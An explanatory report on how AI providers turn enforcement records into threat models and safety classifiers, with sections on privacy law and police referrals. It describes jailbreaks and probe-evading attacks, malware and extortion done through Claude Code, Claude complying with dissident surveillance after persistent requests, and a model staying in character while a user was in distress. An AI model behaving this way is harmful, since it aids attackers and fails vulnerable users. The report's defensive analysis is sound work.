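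*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that a language model can reproduce personal information from its training data. The researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages it seemed likely to have memorised. Of these, 604 were copies of training data, and some contained people's names and contact details. A few appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 is much smaller than current models, and later work found that larger models tend to memorise more, other things being equal.

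Language models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models reproduced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data roughly 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Enforcement records contain a lot of repetition, since a scam network may send the same script, with the same victim's details in it, from hundreds of accounts. Removing duplicates before training therefore helps protect privacy as well as saving computing time. A classifier that returns only a score also exposes less than a model that writes text, although researchers can sometimes infer from the scores whether a particular record was in the training set.

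Deleting a user's data doesn't fully undo training on it. Anthropic says that data from users who change their minds about allowing training stays in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way. A provider that later learns it banned someone by mistake can correct the record, but it can't easily remove that person's conversation from a model trained on it.

### What European law requires

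The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. It still covers a conversation whose username has been replaced with a code if someone could use additional information to link the conversation back to the user. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, applied similar reasoning to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024*. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case.

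*Purpose limitation* means that a company must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways that are incompatible with them. If a provider stored a chat to investigate fraud, it can't assume it may use the same chat to improve its product. However, the GDPR doesn't treat scientific research as incompatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. A study that estimates how common scams are and publishes only totals has a good claim to this treatment, but training a commercial model on the same chats has a weaker one, even if the aim is to make the model safer.

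*Data minimisation* means using only the data the purpose requires. A researcher who wants to know which languages scammers write in needs only language labels, not the messages. A researcher who wants to know what the AI contributed may need the full exchange, because a summary can get that wrong. The rule therefore tends to favour storing different data for different questions instead of keeping one archive for everything.

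Every use also needs a legal basis. For abuse monitoring the natural one is *legitimate interest*, which has a three-part test. First, the company must have a real and lawful interest, and detecting fraud clearly qualifies. Second, the processing must be necessary for that interest, which is harder to show if a less intrusive method, such as Clio, would be enough. Third, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's, which depends partly on what users would reasonably expect. Users can object to processing on this basis, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A provider would have strong grounds to keep enough data to recognise a banned scammer who returns, but weaker grounds to keep that person's unrelated chats for research.

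Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences. Article 10 of the GDPR allows private companies to process such data only where EU or national law authorises it, with appropriate safeguards. It isn't clear how much of a provider's files this covers. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that it includes information about a criminal investigation even if nobody was convicted, and British law explicitly includes alleged offences. A company's own note that an account "probably belongs to a fraud ring" is further from a court case, but it is the same kind of accusation, and the accused has fewer protections. Providers would be unwise to assume that calling the fraud a "policy violation" avoids Article 10.

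### Why child abuse material is different

For most misuse, the question is how long a provider may keep the content and who may see it, but possessing child sexual abuse material is itself a crime in the US and most other countries. Each further viewing or copy also harms the child again. US law requires a provider to report apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and to preserve what it reported for a year. The provider may keep it longer only to reduce online child sexual exploitation, and there is no general exception for AI research.

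These duties override the privacy arrangements described above. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse material for manual review, even when a customer has zero data retention. Its reports to NCMEC may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child. OpenAI says that NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police.

A safety team therefore can't collect these files and train on them as it might with scam messages. It can use hashes, which can't be turned back into the image, or counts and descriptions that contain no illegal material. Thiel (2023) had to work this way at Stanford when searching LAION-5B, a public set of links to billions of images used to train image generators. Hash-matching services and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the suspected images and confirmed about 1,000 of them, so the Stanford researchers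 didn't have to look at the material.

### When a ban should lead to a police report

Police can ask a provider for data, or the provider can approach the police. OpenAI (2025) promises to answer government requests only when they come with valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. Total requests, including those for non-content data such as account details, rose from 309 in that period to 794 in the next six months. Anthropic received two requests for content in the second half of 2025 and provided data for both. Requests are few compared with the number of users, but they mean that a stored file can end up with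 the police even if the company never meant to send it.

Deciding when to approach the police without a request is harder. OpenAI faced this decision with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose attack in British Columbia also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the shooter's account and that human reviewers considered a police referral as well as a ban. The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was the standard for telling the police.

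O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The company would have referred the account under the new criteria. This admission is significant, but it doesn't establish that the reviewers misapplied the old rule or that the police could have prevented the shooting.

Outsiders can't yet judge either question from the conversations themselves. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general said the company had refused to give the government the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents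 for a separate investigation, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The letter also shows a weakness of banning dangerous users. OpenAI discovered the shooter's second ChatGPT account only after the shooter's name became public. A ban closes an account but doesn't make the person less dangerous, and the provider may lose track of someone it was worried about. If reviewers think a user might hurt someone, they should keep considering the case after the ban.

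How certain should they be before calling the police? Suppose a referral prevents harm $b$ if the user really would have attacked, and causes harm $c$ if the user is harmless. A referral does more good than harm on average when the probability of an attack, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If preventing an attack matters 99 times as much as sparing a harmless person a police visit, the threshold is 1%. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 people referred would be harmless. The value of $b$ must also allow for the chance that the police do nothing useful. The value of $c$ can be large, because a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who hear about such visits may stop telling anyone, human or machine, about violent thoughts. Estimates of $p$ based on text alone are very uncertain, because fiction, anger and planning can look alike.

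European law can allow companies to report individual cases to the police but is less permissive of systematic reporting. The introduction to the GDPR treats reporting a possible crime in an individual case as a legitimate interest. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a private company generally can't rely on legitimate interest to collect and share data to help the police, because that is unrelated to its business. The Digital Services Act, however, requires hosting services to notify the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life. It is unsettled whether a private chat with an AI model counts as hosting.

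For most users, the practical protection is the provider's own threshold for sharing their data. OpenAI's European policy allows it to share personal data with authorities or "industry peers" if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone broke its terms. OpenAI could therefore make its referral criteria more flexible without asking users to agree to new terms. A person who described violent fantasies to ChatGPT in early 2025 might have expected, at worst, to lose the account. After the criteria changed, the same messages could lead to a police visit, even if the person hadn't stated a plan.

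In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators published the results of a joint investigation into OpenAI that began in 2023. Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reports that the federal commissioner upheld the complaint against the company. The article also mentions chief executive Sam Altman's apology to the Tumbler Ridge victims for not alerting the police. The two criticisms are compatible, because the investigation concerned how OpenAI had handled Canadians' personal information in ChatGPT's early models, not whether it should warn the police about a dangerous user. A provider could collect less data about everyone and still report more of the few people who seem likely to kill someone. To make that acceptable, it would have to publish its criteria, tell users when they change, and report how many referrals turned out to be mistaken.

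## How does a set of banned accounts become a threat model?

A case file describes what particular people did, while a threat model also has to cover what other people might do. Analysts can get from one to the other in five steps:

1. Summarise each case, including who acted, what they wanted, what they did and what the AI contributed.
2. Code the actions by replacing free descriptions with terms from a shared list, so that cases can be counted and compared.
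3. Put the coded actions in order on the path to harm, from choosing a target to profiting from the attack.
4. Find the steps that limit the actor because they take the most time, money or knowledge.
5. Judge where AI removes one of those limits.

The last two steps are the hardest, and the imaginary investment scam shows why. Suppose the scammers employ ten workers who can each keep up 20 conversations, so they work on 200 targets at a time. If 2% of targets pay each month, there are 4 victims a month. Once AI writes the messages, each worker can manage 100 conversations, and the same 2% would make 20 victims. But the scammers' bank accounts can take only 10 payments a month before a bank notices. AI therefore raises the number of victims from 4 to 10 a month, and the scam is now limited by its bank accounts rather than by how many conversations its workers can manage.

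An analyst who stopped at the third step would expect 20 victims and might overlook the banks as a place to stop the scam. The provider's records also include little about bank accounts unless the scammers discuss them with the chatbot. To find the limits, analysts usually need to know more about the crime than the records contain.

Attackers are sometimes limited by what they know. IANS's *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) describes an unknown group that attacked several Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, relying heavily on Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to the security firm Dragos, the group also used AI to look for a way into a local water utility's industrial systems, apparently with no background in such systems. AI saves labour in the scam, but here it may have pointed the attackers to a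 target they wouldn't have considered.

### A shared vocabulary for attacks

For hacking, the usual shared list is ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". It sorts attackers' behaviour into *tactics*, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and *techniques*, which are ways of reaching those goals, such as sending a deceptive email to get into a network. The October 2026 version for business networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques.

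Two analysts can still code the same attack differently. MITRE ATT&CK lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign run largely by Claude, while Anthropic counts 30. The MITRE entry omits at least three that Anthropic names, including compressing the stolen data. MITRE cites published accounts of the campaign, while Anthropic had access to the conversations themselves, so the difference may come more from the evidence than from the analysts' judgment. Whatever the cause, a difference of one or two techniques between two actors means very little.

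The list also changes. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the April version split a large tactic, Defense Evasion, into two. To compare this year's cases with last year's, a company has to recode the old ones, which it can do only if it still has the conversations or good summaries of them.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest published attempt to code enforcement records this way. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts, and investigators found others. For each account, the team produced a summary, extracted the actions it described, and matched them to the version of ATT&CK then in use. This gave 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics in that version.

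Most of the accounts had used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 560 accounts (67%) had used it to develop malware, and 65% had used it to disguise files or code so that security products would miss them. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for *lateral movement*, or getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. About 80% had misused Claude Code.

The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues note that five years ago such a range might have indicated a well-funded and technically mature operation, but it no longer reliably does. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

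TechTarget reports a similar figure of 15 techniques from Verizon's annual data breach report. Anthropic supplied Verizon with the first 11 months of the same data, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers | Where the judgment comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known threats, efforts to avoid detection | Includes a skill grade that Claude assigns from the actor's prompts and use of tools |
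| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the requested harm, and through which product | Gives the most points for the API and for coding agents such as Claude Code |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences | Safety classifiers and investigators |

Traditional risk formulas multiply these three factors, so an attack with no impact scores zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to notice someone who has built working malware but isn't known to have used it. That person could score 70, while someone who has harmed real victims and gets 20 points for threat, 20 for vulnerability and 25 for impact would score 65. That ordering makes sense for deciding whom to investigate next. But the score measures how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

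They report three main results from the scores. Skill was only weakly related to risk, with a correlation of 0.28 after they removed the skill grade from the score to avoid comparing it with itself. The number of techniques was also weakly related, at 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that skill and the number of techniques each account for less than a tenth of the variation in risk. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

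### Are skill and risk really so weakly related?

Skill and risk could be more closely related among attackers in general than in these 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues chose accounts that they knew enough about to code. If investigators look closely at every dangerous account, but a less dangerous one leaves enough detail only when its owner is skilled and does elaborate work, the study would miss unskilled, low-risk accounts. Skill would then look less closely related to risk than it is. Random errors in Claude's skill grades would also weaken the measured correlation.

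The result for products is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk among people who used only the chat interface, the API or coding agents, even though the formula adds points for using the API or coding agents. The extra points may be too few to matter, or chat users may have scored higher on something else, perhaps because they had to be more blatant before anyone noticed them.

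Guru and colleagues' score can't establish their conclusion that the actors who gain the most uplift aren't necessarily the most skilled. It doesn't compare what an actor did with what the same actor would have managed without AI. An expert might score high for a break-in that would have succeeded a day later without AI, while a beginner who wrote a first piece of crude malware might score low despite gaining much more from Claude.

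The finding about lateral movement has a similar weakness. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. But Guru and colleagues say lateral movement has one of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so the formula may have produced part of the gap. Even without the score, it is still reasonable to worry more about these accounts, since someone who moves between computers on a victim's network has already broken in.

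### Did the accounts become more dangerous?

The rise from 33% to 56% is the study's most striking result, but it has several possible explanations that don't involve any change in what attackers did. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Detection alone could explain the whole rise if accounts with medium risk or higher became about 2.5 times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones, which is a large change but not an absurd one. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, close to the middle of the study period, and its investigators presumably knew better what to look for afterwards.

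Anthropic's classifiers make this hard to check because they help find accounts and also contribute to the score. If a classifier wrongly treats classroom security exercises as attacks, it can get students banned and raise their impact scores. If Anthropic made the classifier more sensitive halfway through the year, the average score could rise for that reason alone.

Newer models could have the same effect. The vulnerability part of the score depends on how far the model can enable the requested harm, so an identical request could score higher when Claude is more capable. The risk would really have increased, but because of the model rather than a change in the attackers.

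The threshold also makes the change look bigger. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, an average rise of about 6 points would be enough to move the share above the threshold from 33% to 56%.

The coded actions changed much less than the scores. The median stayed at 16 techniques in both halves, and early-stage work remained far more common than late-stage work. Guru and colleagues did find some movement towards activity inside victims' networks. The use of Claude to identify accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These shifts seem too small to explain most of the rise in scores, which must then have come largely from the parts of the score that outsiders can't check.

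Outside evidence also supports this direction, including Google's finding of a shift towards autonomous tools. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* (Morris) reports one of Google's cases from the second quarter of 2026, in which a suspected criminal used a coding chatbot to build and run a mass password-theft campaign in less than six hours. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar trend among state-linked and criminal hackers.

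Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary is more sceptical about change in general. In a talk described in MITRE ATT&CK's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, he argued that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, and that new technology and shifts in what defenders can see create an illusion of change. Both views can be right if attackers are using AI agents to carry out familiar techniques. Attackers therefore probably used AI more often for live operations as the year went on, but the 1.7-fold increase shouldn't be treated as a measure of how quickly this use grew.

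Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of actors using AI for hacking is growing. That may well be true, but the accounts were chosen for their detail, so they can't be used to measure whether the number of actors is growing.

### The action that had no code

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, even though Guru and colleagues counted only 30 techniques for it, fewer than for several low-risk actors. The group stood out for its *orchestration*. It had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide for itself what to try next. ATT&CK had codes for the individual stages but none for linking them this way.

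The study's most secure conclusion is that counting an attacker's techniques can badly underrate the attacker, because one clear case is enough to show this. The conclusion doesn't depend on the risk score, since Anthropic had confirmed that the group broke into several organisations.

The gap in the vocabulary also limits the rest of the study. Guru and colleagues write that all 13,873 actions fitted ATT&CK's categories, but they were extracting ATT&CK techniques, so an action without a code was unlikely to be counted. A team that wants its threat model to include new behaviour should keep a category for actions that fit nowhere else and review it regularly.

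MITRE has since expanded the list. In its October 2026 ATT&CK notes, it announced new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and added the campaign against the Mexican government. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, counts nine additions, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Prompt injection targets AI systems, so adding it doesn't fill the gap that GTG-1002 exposed.

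### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

Google DeepMind had taken the opposite approach a year earlier. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked which steps of an attack take the most resources and whether AI could reduce the resources needed. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's wider files on security breaches to choose seven common types of attack, such as phishing, malware and attacks that exploit unknown flaws.

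They compare this selection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. The basket stays roughly the same while analysts track its price, so they can test how much cheaper each new model makes the same attacks. Analysts also need to update the basket as attackers change their methods.

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the expensive steps by analysing detailed reconstructions of past breaches and surveying ten Google security experts. The experts considered 13 major attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme and the WannaCry ransomware. They estimated how many days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a *bottleneck*.

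Weaponization, the phase in which attackers build their tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for about 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for about 19%. If AI halved the cost of a phase that makes up 36% of the total, the attack would cost 18% less. Halving the cost of delivering the malware, which averaged about 8% of the total, would save only 4%.

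The ranking of the phases is more useful than the dollar figures, which are uncertain because only one or two experts estimated the cost of each attack. The final phase, in which attackers carry out their goal, cost an average of $525,000 in attacks where it was a bottleneck. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software supplier, that average drops to $16,500.

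Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, and they judged that it couldn't yet give attackers a breakthrough capability. It succeeded at only about 6% of the tasks that involved exploiting flaws. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group used Claude in 2026 to produce more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

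The framework itself has aged better. It uses enforcement records to decide which attacks to study, then uses experts and tests to estimate the effect of AI separately. A biased classifier could still affect the choice of attacks, but not the test results. The records have their own bias, because the information on Gemini misuse covered hacking groups that Google already knew about. The chosen attacks could therefore leave out those that unknown groups prefer.

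The two studies also suggest different priorities. Guru and colleagues treat building malware as ordinary because most accounts did it, and they worry more about the few that used Claude inside a victim's network. But if building tools is often the most expensive part of a major attack, the most common use of AI may also be where it saves attackers the most. The experts estimated the cost of some of the most damaging attacks in history, though, and much of the malware in Anthropic's records is probably far simpler. A good threat model would therefore distinguish between someone who asks Claude to tidy up a crude password stealer and someone developing a tool that would otherwise take a team several months.

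It would also need to account for who the attacker is. A median Google security expert already understands computer networks, so the estimates assign no cost to that knowledge. For a beginner, lacking it could be the main obstacle, and AI that removes that obstacle would enable an attack the beginner couldn't otherwise carry out, rather than just reduce its cost. The Mexican case may be an early example, and a model based only on experts' costs could miss it.

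### Paths without past cases

Past cases are a good guide to most attacks if Donohue is right that attackers keep using the same methods, but they are a poor guide to an attack that only became possible with the latest model. MITRE ATT&CK includes only techniques that real attackers have used, not hypothetical ones or ones seen only in a lab. This keeps speculation out of a list that defenders rely on, but a threat model built entirely from ATT&CK will always lag behind new attacks.

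MITRE handles this differently in ATLAS, a related catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham (2026) describes a new filter that lets readers separate well-established techniques from less mature ones. A provider could do the same in its threat model by marking each step as something people have done, testers have shown to be possible, or experts think is plausible.

Expert scenarios can supply the plausible steps. Experts start with a harm rather than a case and work backwards. To damage a water utility, for example, an attacker would need a way into its network, some knowledge of the equipment, and a way to cause damage before staff intervened. The Mexican case provides evidence only about getting into the network. Experts can ask which of the other two requirements would stop most attackers today, and whether AI could supply what those attackers lack.

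Red-teamers can then test some of their answers, for example by giving a model a replica of the utility's control system and seeing how far it gets with and without human help. Anthropic does something similar on a larger scale in Project Glasswing, which studies its most capable model's hacking abilities before the wider public gets access. A successful test shows that a step is possible, though not that anyone wants to take it. A failed test is weaker evidence that the step is impossible, because a better model or a more patient attacker might succeed.

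Experts can miss threats too, because they may concentrate on spectacular attacks and overlook dull misuse, such as the Moscow buyer's use of Claude for routine purchasing that probably broke trade controls. They can also expect the wrong kind of user. Anthropic designed its biology classifier with novices in mind, probably relying mostly on expert scenarios because there were hardly any real cases to learn from. It later found skilled venom and toxin researchers who didn't fit that description. Without scenarios, a team would have had no reason to build the classifier, but it also needed real cases to learn about these researchers.

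## How can enforcement records train models and classifiers?

A provider can use its enforcement records to train the model itself, a classifier that runs beside the model, and a system that scores accounts on their history. Each uses different information to make decisions, so each needs different records.

| What the provider trains | What it decides from | Records that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own behaviour (safety training) | The current conversation | Full conversations in which the model should have answered differently |
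| A classifier | A request, a response or a stretch of conversation | Reviewed passages, harmful and harmless, each with its own label |
| An account score | Weeks of activity, payment details, links to other accounts | Case files on whole operations, with dates |

A Chinese studio used Claude to play invented people on its dating apps. Anthropic found a few exchanges in which a real user told one of these characters about a serious illness or acute distress. Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its reply. A provider can train a model to answer such messages differently because the conversation contains all the information the model needs.

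Training the model to refuse the role-play would be a mistake, because that would also block honest companion apps. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and the evidence of deception was in its developer documents, which described a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the apps. An account-level system might have linked that programming work to the roughly 2.4 million role-play messages.

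When an abuser's request is identical to an ordinary user's, a model that sees only the request has to treat them alike. Suppose one in 10,000 buyers who use a chatbot is evading trade controls, and a typical purchasing request is 1.2 times as likely to come from an evader as from anyone else. After one request, the chance that the buyer is an evader is still only about 0.012%. If 60 requests each add independent evidence of that strength, the odds become

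$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 1.2^{60} \approx 5.6$$

or about 85%. Requests from one user overlap in practice, so the evidence would build up more slowly, but it can't build up at all unless something keeps track of the earlier requests. Teaching the model to refuse each one would block thousands of honest buyers for every evader.

### From a case file to a training set

Suppose investigators have closed a case on 30 linked accounts in the imaginary investment scam from earlier. Staff first select the passages that show the misuse, because scammers also ask for recipes and help with visa forms. If every conversation from the 30 accounts were used as a training example of fraud, a classifier could learn to treat visa forms as suspicious. For safety training, the most useful passages are those in which the model helped with the scam, since it needs little further training on requests it already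 refuses.

Someone then writes the response the model should have given, although training a classifier requires only a label. The model should refuse to help pressure a pensioner into sending more money, but it should explain how such scams work to a user who asks. If the provider's terms allow it to train on these conversations, staff also remove details that identify victims and other people. Invented names are probably better than blanks, because a classifier might learn to treat blanks as a sign of fraud.

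Next, a language model rewrites the examples in other languages and with other cover stories. Staff add similar but harmless examples, such as a bank's fraud-awareness leaflet, a novelist's dialogue or a letter from a real financial adviser. Without these, the classifier could learn to flag any mention of investments.

After training, the provider needs to test the model or classifier on actors and dates that weren't in the training data. If 24 of the 30 accounts go into training and six into the test, and all 30 used the same script, the classifier can pass by recognising the script. Keeping the whole network out of the training data prevents this. Testing on cases from later months gives some idea of how quickly the training becomes outdated.

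The last step is to measure how often the new model or classifier blocks harmless requests, which are called *wrongful refusals*. A low overall rate can hide a high rate for one group of users. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 come from fraud investigators at banks. If the classifier wrongly blocks 400 of the investigators' requests and no others, the overall rate is 0.04%, but the rate for investigators is 40%.

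### How OpenAI trained its moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early pipeline of this kind, which OpenAI used to train a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some of the training data came from real use of OpenAI's models. The hard part was finding enough violations. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts, or about one in 2,500, involved self-harm.

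OpenAI used *active learning*, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. It took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest classifier. Labellers received some texts chosen at random, some that scored as likely violations, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. OpenAI then retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

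Markov and colleagues tested active learning in three rounds, choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000 each time. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The share of rule-breaking texts rose 10-fold to 22-fold, depending on the category, and the classifier improved more in every category than it did with randomly chosen texts.

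They also compared training sets by testing classifiers on OpenAI's own traffic. The scores below combine precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled production examples | 0.843 | 0.621 |

More data may explain some of the last improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because the classifier got worse when Markov and colleagues added a large amount of carelessly labelled synthetic text.

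The smaller, carefully built synthetic set helped because it included harmless sentences that resembled hateful ones. An early version of the classifier had rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, so the researchers wrote pairs of sentences that applied the same insult to a group of people and to an object such as a blanket. They did this so that neither the insult nor the mention of a group would be enough by itself for the classifier to rate a sentence as hateful.

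Moderation of hate and self-harm content is close to the best case for training on records, since a reader can usually recognise either in the text itself. Fraud is often harder to recognise because the same message can be honest or dishonest depending on who sends it.

### Learning from a single attack

An enforcement team that has just found a new *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether one example is enough to defend against it. They gave their defences one successful attack from each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy that kept the method but changed the harmful goal.

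The strongest defence was a small classifier trained on the variants and on harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with its threshold set to keep the refusal rate about the same. On average across three protected models, new attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using altered versions of the strategies succeeded 93.6% less often.

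Most of this benefit came from the variants. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers trained on the six original examples alone, and about 1.3% of the time when they used all the variants. A simpler defence that searched for telltale text patterns also worked well against the original strategies, but lost much more of its effectiveness when the attacks changed.

These results support turning a new discovery into training data quickly, but they probably overstate how long the protection would last. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the method until it worked. They also assume that the provider can recognise a successful attack afterwards. They acknowledge that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage. Rapid response therefore suits the investment scam, where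 each message does limited harm, much better than it suits biological weapons.

### What the 2026 classifiers learn from

Three detailed accounts from 2026 suggest that companies still train misuse detectors largely on attacks that people or models wrote for the purpose. Real traffic is more useful to them for teaching detectors what harmless use looks like, or for counting false alarms.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training examples are synthetic and follow a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. A *probe* checks every exchange with almost no extra computation. It is a tiny classifier that takes as input the numbers the main model computes as it processes text, and it passes about 5.5% of exchanges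 to a larger classifier.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with 0.38% for the first published version, but the new design probably explains little of the drop, because the older design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison. The new design's clearer advantages are that it needs much less compute and resists attacks better. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious weakness but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

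The study follows the rule about held-out actors by comparing probes with larger classifiers on about 7,000 attack exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into training. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did, which a low overall refusal rate would hide. They suggest training future versions on data that looks more like production traffic.

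Google DeepMind already trains classifiers partly on ordinary traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with hacking. Security experts collected and labelled the basic attacks. They also collected near-misses, such as a question about how a famous breach happened. Many of the harmless examples came from ordinary traffic with personal information removed. When the researchers set the alarm threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

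Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on data unlike the training data. Their preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of the near-misses. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that a model had rewritten as part of a story. A simpler probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones. A provider that tested only on prompts like its training data would not have discovered these errors. They say their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

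The newest of the three systems, from the AI company Reflection AI, is a probe trained on over a million labelled passages (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). Most of the passages came from an automated attacker and outside suppliers, but some came from deployment. Each passage has its own label, so a harmful request is labelled separately from the model's refusal of it. If the language model doing the labelling couldn't decide on a label, the passage stayed in the conversation as context, but the probe wasn't trained directly on it.

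The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. The researchers had set both to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. But a language model produced the labels, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that model, and the test can't show whether the probe has learned to miss the same kinds of harm.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic then began building a classifier specifically for this activity, along with another new detection method. In a 2026 case involving state monitoring of Chinese dissidents, Claude correctly refused a request but gave in when the user persisted. In a related case, it complied across many sessions. Anthropic said it was using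 these findings to build new safeguards and train its models. It doesn't say how much detection or refusal improved in either year, so outsiders can't judge what the cases contributed.

### Wrong labels

Bans and dismissed flags are both unreliable training labels. A provider that trains a classifier on bans without checking the reasons for them might teach it to recognise people from unsupported countries instead of scammers.

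Scattered labelling mistakes are easier to find than consistent ones. Markov and colleagues periodically split their training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. They set aside texts whose scores didn't match their labels. If an audit of some of these texts found more than 30% mislabelled, labellers relabelled all of them. This would catch occasional slips, such as a tired reviewer clicking the wrong button. But if reviewers regularly mistake crime fiction for fraud, both classifiers will learn that mistake, and their scores will match the wrong labels.

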